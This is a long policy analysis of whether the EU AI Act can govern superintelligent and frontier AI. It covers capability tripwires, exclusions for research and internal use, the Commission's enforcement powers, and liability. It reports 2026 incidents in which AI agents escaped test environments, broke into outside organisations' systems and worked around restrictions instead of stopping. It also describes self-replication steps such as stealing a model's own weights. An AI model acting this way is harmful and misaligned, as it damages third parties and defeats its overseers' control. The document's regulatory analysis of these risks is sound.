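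In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is understandable, because changing a threshold is easier than designing criteria, but the EU thereby put off the work most relevant to superintelligence.

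The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of Article 51 that took effect with the Omnibus in July. On 18 November, national representatives on the AI Board reviewed the latest AI capabilities and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The meeting summary mentions no plan to change the threshold, and the Commission has not announced a date for changing it.

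### Testing a definition in advance

Officials could not use a better test for the existing class to tell when a model had become superintelligent. Special rules for superintelligence would need a definition that inspectors could check, preferably one written before the first such system existed.

The usual definition of superintelligence requires comparing a system with people. Suppose inspectors chose 500 difficult tasks and asked three specialists to spend 40 hours each on every task. That would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 years of one person's working time, which a government could afford. But inspectors would have to decide which 500 tasks represent all of human thought, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them.

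They would also have no reliable way to tell how close an earlier model was. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each unit always means the same difference. A regulator who sees a model's score rise from 60% to 70% therefore cannot calculate how much more the model must improve to become superintelligent.

Tests also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered it 15 months later. If a law took as long to pass as the AI Act, a benchmark written into it might be useless before the law applied.

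EU law already accepts some predictions about models that do not exist yet. Developers estimate how much computation training will use before it begins, and a developer that disputes its model's classification can submit forecasts of how the model will score. Legislators could require similar forecasts for dangerous capabilities. However, forecasts are most reliable when a new model differs little from earlier ones, and a superintelligent system might differ much more.

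Officials could partly test a legal definition of superintelligence by checking whether inspectors agree on the results and whether companies can cheat. They could not confirm that the definition identified superintelligence, because there would be no example to try it on.

### Which tripwires would work

Tripwires, like the earlier triggers in the British and American bills, avoid some of this difficulty because they activate a rule before a system becomes superintelligent. The risk tiers in developers' safety frameworks work similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. Testers can check for this ability by giving novices a simulated version of the task and comparing how many succeed with and without the model.

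Automated AI research is probably the most important tripwire for superintelligence, but it is hard to define because the shift from helpful assistant to independent researcher is gradual. A legislator would have to choose a point in that shift, such as when a model first completes a month-long research project without help.

Measuring progress towards that point is getting harder. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the evaluator METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) confirmed that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Calibrating a month-long test would also take a month of researchers' time, while the next model was already in training.

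Self-replication is easier to recognise, because a model either can or cannot copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that divides the process into steps such as obtaining money, stealing the model's own parameters and staying active on a new machine. Testers can run these steps in a closed environment. Developers would also lose little business from a ban on this behaviour, because few customers want a model that spreads by itself.

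But self-replication is weak evidence of intelligence. Simple computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, and a superintelligent system might never try to. A test based on self-replication would detect one dangerous way of escaping human control but miss a system that stayed where it was and manipulated its owners.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more technical threshold based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on a series of limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks pretraining loss is a much better measure than computation alone because it accounts for more efficient training.

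One advantage of loss is that developers already record it. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities. Regulators would also need every company to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of its training data.

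In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest looking at what a company does instead of what its model can do. Governments or companies would limit the computation spent on making AI more capable, while still allowing safety research. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Inspectors could apply such a rule today, since it does not depend on recognising superintelligence, but they would need access to the company's internal operations.

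Of these tripwires, self-replication would be the easiest for the EU to write into law, and automated research would give the most useful warning. Without new legislation, the Commission could add either to the indicators that place a model in the top class, but this would change little for the leading models, which are already in that class. Only Parliament and the Council could attach a new consequence to a tripwire, such as a duty to stop.

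## Does the Act apply before a model is released?

Most of the Act's rules start to apply when a company puts an AI system or model on the EU market, and this would be true even of a superintelligent model. A dangerous model could do harm before then, for example if thieves stole it during training or it copied itself onto other computers during testing. Its developer might also never sell it, because a model that does AI research better than any person could be worth more if the company kept it for its own research.

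AI companies already use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment* means making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary chapter he revised in May 2026, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a May 2026 report in which METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That lead is short today, but it would matter more if a company used that time to let the model build its successor. Several researchers he cites fear that such models could improve too fast for people to understand or control.

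### The exclusion for work before release

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* page, which marks the changes made in 2026, shows that the Omnibus did not change this exclusion. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

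Read literally, these clauses exempt everything a laboratory does before release, including the training run. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes roughly this view and states that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The European Commission gives the same impression in an online FAQ, where it says that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.

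Other parts of the law are hard to reconcile with that. Article 55 requires developers in the top class to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models. Recital 114, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, and for measures throughout its lifecycle. Legislators would have had little reason to write this if the Act did not apply before release.

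The provisions are consistent if the Act lets companies experiment freely but allows them to sell the result only if they did the safety work beforehand. Similarly, a company cannot sell a drug without records of its trials. A developer that did not evaluate its model would break the law only when it released the model. Under this reading, the Act would not address a model that escaped during training and never reached the market.

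A single organisation, the AI safety group Apollo Research, has described the boundary in two ways. One version of its summary lists pre-training and post-training among the activities outside the Act, while another version on its website lists only experimentation and planning. The difference is large because almost everything that makes a model dangerous happens during pre-training and post-training.

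The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer that deliberately tested an unreleased AI agent on the live internet might not be covered. An agent that broke out of a closed test would be a harder case, because its developer had not meant to test it in the real world.

### When a model's lifecycle begins

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs before that do not count. Once the large run begins, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore says that the duties apply from the start of pre-training.

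Notification is the clearest example of a duty that can arise before release, because a company reserves computing power in advance and so usually knows before training whether its model will cross the compute threshold. Legislators explained in Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, that early notification helps the AI Office anticipate models coming onto the market. In April 2025, the legal news service Lexis+ reported that the Commission had accepted in a question-and-answer paper that some duties, including notification, apply during development.

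However, the duties fall on a "provider", and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. A company that has already announced a European release can hardly object to notifying early. One that hasn't decided whether to sell its model could argue that it is not yet a provider and may never become one. If it released the model a year later, the Commission could argue that the duties had applied since pre-training, but the riskiest part of the work might already be over.

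The Code of Practice partly avoids this problem for companies that have signed it, because they promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable, and that promise expressly covers development. The Code also defines "use" of a model to include the signatory's own use. But the Code is meant to help companies comply with the Act, so a signatory could argue that its promises do not cover a model outside the Act.

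### Scientific research

Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion still applies once the system is in use, unlike the one for work before release. If it covered AI research in general, a company could run thousands of automated researchers without any duties under the Act.

That is unlikely, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the system is put into service. The Act defines neither term. Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Its definition of product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

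Applied to AI, this would give two tests, scale and purpose. Researchers who train a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be doing scientific research. Engineers who use a model to speed up training on their company's chips would be doing product-oriented research. An automated laboratory that builds its owner's next commercial model clearly belongs in the second category.

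Pistillo himself sees problems with the comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the EU's privacy law counts technological development as scientific research regardless of the project's size. Purpose can also be unclear, since an idea from basic research may soon become the basis of a product. He also leaves open what happens if a company puts a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science. The system might qualify for the exclusion even though the model does not.

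The exclusion sets no limit on how capable a system can be. A non-profit institute that built a superintelligent system purely to study it could have a good claim to be exempt, however dangerous the system was. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper for machine-learning researchers, warns that ordinary ways of publishing research can bring scientists within the Act. The law can therefore be stricter with an academic who shares a modest system than with an institute that builds a far more powerful one and does not release it.

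### Internal use

Recital 97 is the most important text on models that a company keeps for itself. It includes three statements that pull in different directions, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* page:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
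- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Pistillo builds his main argument on the first statement. A model on its own can do little, so a company that wants it to do research has to connect it to tools, data and computers, which turns it into a system. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If staff in the EU use the system, it is in service, and the model inside it counts as on the market.

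The second statement seems to settle the question unless the third overrides it, as the European Commission thinks it does. The Commission's question-and-answer paper *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception for internal processes to models without systemic risk. On that view, the exception could never cover a superintelligent model. A company could reply that "relevant" obligations means those that already apply for some other reason, and that a recital cannot extend the Act beyond its articles.

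The European Commission was more cautious in its July 2025 guidelines. It listed internal use as a way of placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. It did not repeat that models with systemic risk never qualify for the exception. Pistillo cites the internal-use example to support a broader theory that any use of a model in its developer's own business could count as placing it on the market. The example covers only some internal use, and he admits that his theory would nearly erase the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

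His best argument is that if the Act exempted internal general-purpose models but not internal systems built on simpler models, it would regulate the weaker technology and leave out the stronger one. Legislators probably did not intend that. But they wrote separate triggers for systems and models in Article 2(1), and a court might decide that only legislators can close the gap.

No court has ruled on these questions. Christoph Winter said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". He edits the legal commentary, which began publication in April 2026.

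### Military and national security systems

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. A company that sold the same system to an army and to banks would still have to follow the Act when dealing with the banks, because the system would not be exclusively for military use.

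The military exclusion mentions only AI systems, whereas the two research exclusions also mention models. A lawyer could therefore argue that the developer of a powerful general-purpose model keeps its duties even if its only customer is an army. But the same paragraph of the Act protects each country's powers over national security, and a government that built a model for itself would not be selling it to anyone. So a secret military project to build superintelligence would almost certainly be outside the Act, even if an EU government ran it.

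### A model used only inside an American company

A company has no duties under the Act if it trains a model in Texas, only its American staff use the model, and the results stay in the United States. Article 2(1) applies the Act only where there is some connection with the EU. If the company also has no plans to release the model in the EU, it does not have to notify the Commission, however much computation it uses.

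Now suppose the company gives engineers in its Dublin office access. On Pistillo's reading, the system is now in service in the EU and the model inside it counts as being on the market, so all the duties for models with systemic risk apply. The company would probably invoke the exception for purely internal use, but under the Commission's 2024 answer, that exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The company could avoid the argument by denying its Dublin staff access.

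If the engineers in Dublin receive only the model's results, the Act could still apply through Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. But the provision concerns systems, and AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the system's provider would have hardly any duties.

A third possibility is harder for the company to avoid. If it sells a chatbot in the EU and relies on the secret model to write the chatbot's code or check it for misuse, the Commission could call that use essential for providing a service. AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so this could soon apply to many of their internal models. The company could argue that this use isn't essential because people could do the same work more slowly, but that would become less believable as the model improved.

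### The same model after a weaker version goes on sale

In the next case, the company sells a weaker version in the EU and keeps training the full version for its own researchers. Whether the Act covers the full version depends mostly on how the company made the weaker one. If both come from the same large pre-training run, the European Commission treats them as one model, because it counts any later development by the same company as part of the same lifecycle. The company would then have to evaluate the full version, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, even though no customer could use it.

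A signatory of the Code would also have to tell the AI Office about the stronger version. Pistillo quotes a passage requiring the Model Report to describe the versions of a model that are on sale "and/or used", including how their risks differ.

The company could object that the full version is a new model still in development. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Act does not define what separates one model from another. If six more months of training turned an ordinary assistant into an expert researcher, calling them the same model might seem strange. But the Commission's approach prevents a company from escaping its duties by giving each new version a different name.

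If the weaker version comes from its own smaller pre-training run, the two are separate models, and the internal one is in the same position as in the first case. It is less clear whether a distilled model is separate from its parent. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, which suggests that a distilled model could belong to its parent's lifecycle. But the Commission leaves the compute used to train the parent out of the distilled model's total, as it would for two separate models. A company that wanted to keep its strongest model outside the Act would have good reason to sell a distilled version.

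### A model trained in the EU and never sold

Finally, suppose a company trains the model in a rented data centre in Finland and never sells it. The Act does not apply merely because the computers are in the EU, since the location of training is not one of the triggers in Article 2(1). Until somebody uses the model, the exclusion for work before release applies, although the company must still obey other EU laws, such as those on personal data.

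If the company's own staff in Finland then use the model, the arguments about Dublin apply even more strongly, because the whole operation is inside the EU. The Commission could argue that a system is in service and that a model with systemic risk is always covered. The company's best defence would again be that the use is purely internal.

Whether the Act applies is less clear if staff in California remotely operate a model running on computers in the EU, because Pistillo notes that nobody knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". The data centre's owner would probably have no duties under the Act, because it neither developed the model nor uses it under its own authority. The EU plans to spend up to €10 billion on very large computing centres, so it could help pay for training a model that the Act does not cover, but it could attach safety conditions to the money without amending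 the Act.

### California's law on internal use

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models, whereas the EU has left this to interpretation. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months.

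A company covered by this law has obligations to the state even if it has not released its model. The EU, by contrast, might not receive a report on a new model until release, even from a company that has signed the Code.

The Californian law is weaker in other respects. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Developers also set their own limits, much as they do under the Code, so the law gives officials information about internal models but no power to approve or stop them.

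Parliament and the Council could add the words "internal use" to Article 55, but copying California would not be enough to cover a model that never leaves the United States. California can regulate what several leading developers do there because they have their headquarters in the state. The EU would need some other connection to the model. It could require any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to report on every frontier model it uses internally, wherever it keeps them. Most of the leading American developers would then have to report or give up their European customers, but a company that sold nothing in Europe would still not have to report.

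## Can the EU enforce its rules on frontier developers?

Most frontier developers sell models in Europe, and the AI Act clearly covers those models, though a developer can dispute whether it covers a model that has not been released. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to question these companies, test their models, take models off the market and impose fines. Its first serious case grew out of incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. By early December the only formal power it had used in that case was the mildest, the request for information.

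### From questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use formal powers where talks are not sufficient.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

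If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the AI Board but does not need its consent.

Detailed and intrusive rules for these tests took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces them, the Commission can demand the model's parameters and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to see the test questions and train its model to pass.

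The European Commission can also request three kinds of measures from a developer, according to its *Article 93* page. It can ask the company to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". And it can ask the company to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

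Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for better safeguards, but the text does not expressly require one before a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect solid evidence for such a drastic step.

A developer can also offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This could be the most useful power against dangerous research, because a developer can promise measures that the Commission might not be able to order. For example, it could agree to disconnect all its test environments from the internet, including those outside the EU.

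A company that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The same company could be fined up to €3.5 billion for breaking one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on marketing nudifier apps, which is more than it could be fined for failing to control a frontier model.

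Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover was €5 billion last year and €50 billion this year, its maximum fine now would be €150 million, or 0.3% of this year's turnover.

To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

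Enforcement is slow enough that a frontier model could be obsolete before its developer is fined. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

The implementing rules let the Commission act faster in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can block a model from the market on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law, even before opening proceedings.

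### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September. Soares reports that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details.

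On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is close to the measure Pandit had suggested regulators might impose.

None of these systems was superintelligent, but the break-ins raise an enforcement problem that a superintelligent system would also raise. The agents reached outsiders during a laboratory's tests, so people could become victims without buying or using anything.

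OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July disclosures before making them public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. But OpenAI had not filed the required report on its models' escape in May, so the Commission cannot count on companies to report every case. It can also learn of cases through a whistleblower tool it has launched and by interviewing companies' staff during investigations, Fortune (2026) reported.

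### What the Commission has asked

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions went to companies around the world, dozens of them according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

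OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient. By 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement.

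The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on 9 October and then added its own questions. According to the European Commission, the companies had to describe each breakout, explain what they had changed since, and say whether the EU was affected. Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so the Commission would have a weaker case if a break-in affected only American computers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission's requests, but the Commission has not disclosed their answers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

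A formal investigation would be the first step towards a fine, but the implementing rules let the Commission evaluate a model or ask for its recall without opening one.

### Can the Commission punish a failed test?

The companies could argue that the Act excludes research and testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures, and Gori told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model that its developer is still testing.

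The Commission's case would be much easier if the agents ran on a model already on sale in the EU, or on a later version of one, because the Commission treats all versions from the same large training run as a single model. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

A company that was fined could ask the Court of Justice to decide the question. If the Commission won, every frontier developer would know that its duties apply to testing. If the Commission lost, tests like these would remain outside the AI Office's authority until legislators amended the Act. Binding commitments would avoid that risk and make tests safer sooner, but they would leave the law unclear.

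Even a successful order might have little effect. Pandit considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he warned that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He thinks the more important question is which powers can prevent the next incident.

### Who does the checking

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules. Virkkunen said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

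Later reports give slightly different numbers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Three days later, Fortune reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures are close, so they may partly describe the same people. If all 38 were new and joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff to supervise dozens of companies.

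That could be enough to read the companies' answers and to test one or two models thoroughly. It seems insufficient for continuously supervising several laboratories, each of which has far more engineers than the AI Office and releases new models every few months. Access to a model's parameters helps only people who know what to look for in them, and the laboratories can pay such people much more than the Commission can.

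The Commission's legal powers have grown more than its staff. In May 2026, it still relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings, according to Digital Look. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access and fine companies that refuse.

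A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts fills part of the gap. Members serve renewable two-year terms, with at most three from any country. The European Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The panel can warn the AI Office about systemic risks and ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Its members can also carry out evaluations, but the panel cannot order a company to do anything.

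The panel's special meeting in October covered loss of control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor new models, all of which are central to the debate about superintelligence. Most members work in universities, and few can examine a frontier model full-time. They are better suited to deciding what the AI Office should test than to replacing its staff.

The AI Board has a more political role. It gives its opinion before an evaluation, and national governments learn about AI incidents and new capabilities through it. The European Commission expects the Board to meet next in early March 2027. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to wait for a meeting before consulting the Board, and a three-month delay to an urgent evaluation would be a serious weakness.

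### The open letter to national leaders

The Future Society and two other non-profits, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the open letter of November 2026 to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the 27 national governments. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the non-profits.

The signatories wrote that the risks had changed fundamentally during 2026. They pointed to the hacking skills of new models, especially Mythos, and said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk had called the requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

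The signatories also want developers' declarations verified, which would take longer than sending another request. Evaluators could repeat a company's safety tests with the access they already have the right to demand. Checking how much computation a company used in training is harder, because the implementing rules mention the computers that host a model, and the company may have trained it elsewhere. The AI Office would have to compare the company's records with other evidence, such as purchases of chips and electricity.

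The letter went to national leaders, who do not enforce the AI Act themselves but can make enforcement easier. Their governments help decide the EU's budget and can lend experts to Brussels. They can also support the Commission if enforcement leads to a dispute with Washington. Benifei had asked for similar support for the AI Office.

The signatories added that enforcement would benefit European companies. That is plausible for a business that needs protection from AI-driven hacking, or a developer that already follows the rules and competes with one that does not. The benefit is less obvious for a business that depends on an American model and could lose it in a recall.

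### What a recall would leave untouched

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no express power to stop a training run, have a model deleted or have one switched off inside the company. If the Commission found an American model too dangerous and had it withdrawn, the developer could block European customers while its staff in California kept using and improving the model.

A recall might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents involved were taking part in a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI could have run even with no customers in Europe.

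The threat of a recall still has some force. A developer that expects to lose a large market has a reason to fix its tests and safeguards, and it will probably make the same changes everywhere because running two sets of safety procedures is expensive. The threat is weakest against a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence, because that company has less reason to care about European sales.

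A recall would also hurt Europeans. A hospital or factory that had built its software on the model would have to replace it quickly, and rivals in countries that kept the model would gain an advantage. The more European businesses rely on a model, the harder it will be for the Commission to recall it. A recall would therefore be easiest soon after release, when the evidence against the model is likely to be weakest.

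### Withheld products and American pressure

Companies sometimes keep products out of Europe before any regulator acts. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its new models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed AI features for European iPhones until the following spring because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Neither decision had much to do with the AI Act's safety duties, but both show that companies can do without the European market for a while.

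The EU would learn less about a dangerous model that stayed out of Europe, even though its absence might look like a success for the law. A developer that does not sell a model in the EU can argue that it owes the AI Office no report on it. European security agencies might then have to defend hospitals and power grids against a model they had never been able to test.

The US government could also retaliate against enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. Within three weeks, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European companies, naming Siemens and Mistral AI among others. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton from the country in that time. Breton is a former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act. A fine on a leading AI developer could be several times larger than the one on X.

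Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen acknowledged US opposition to international rules but said the EU would keep enforcing its own. So far she has had to defend only requests for information, which are a small burden on the companies, so a fine or recall would be a much better test of her resolve.

The political balance in the United States may be shifting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. But trade and visa threats come mainly from the administration, which those elections did not change. The Commission's strongest argument in Washington may be that the victims of these incidents included American companies, and that some of the developers have asked for stricter rules.

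### Who pays for the damage?

Fining a developer does not compensate the people its model has harmed. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to obtain. People who sue normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the damage, which is difficult when the evidence is inside an AI system they cannot examine. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful behaviour, unless the company showed otherwise.

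The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. When members of Parliament called for its revival in October 2026, Síkela answered that the Commission had supported it but met "big reluctance" from national governments in the Council, and that no agreement was in sight. According to Soares, he added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

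His first point explains why the directive was unlikely to pass, but it doesn't address whether victims need it. Benifei told the same outlet that the directive's withdrawal left people struggling to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes decisions by itself. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with phone chargers, saying everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay if one exploded in someone's house.

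The revised Product Liability Directive does treat AI that way in some cases. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. It has two large gaps for incidents like those of 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, which may be true of a model that escapes during testing. Gori said a manufacturer can similarly argue that the product left its control against the company's will. He asked whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

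If an escaped agent damaged a European company's systems, the company would therefore have to rely mostly on its own country's general negligence law. It could also be unclear who is responsible when one company trains a model, another builds it into a product and a third uses it, a problem Jahangir (2026) discussed with Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

A new liability law could cover these cases by making developers pay for damage their agents cause during tests, whether or not the model is on sale. Victims would then help enforce safety standards without waiting until the AI Office has time to act. Reviving the old proposal would do less, because its rules on disclosing evidence were written for high-risk systems, which general-purpose models are not by default.

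Liability works best for harm that a company can pay for. If a superintelligent system caused a catastrophe, the damages could exceed its developer's assets, and there might be no functioning court to award them. But smaller accidents may come first, and a company that has to pay for those has a reason to improve its containment before it builds something more dangerous.
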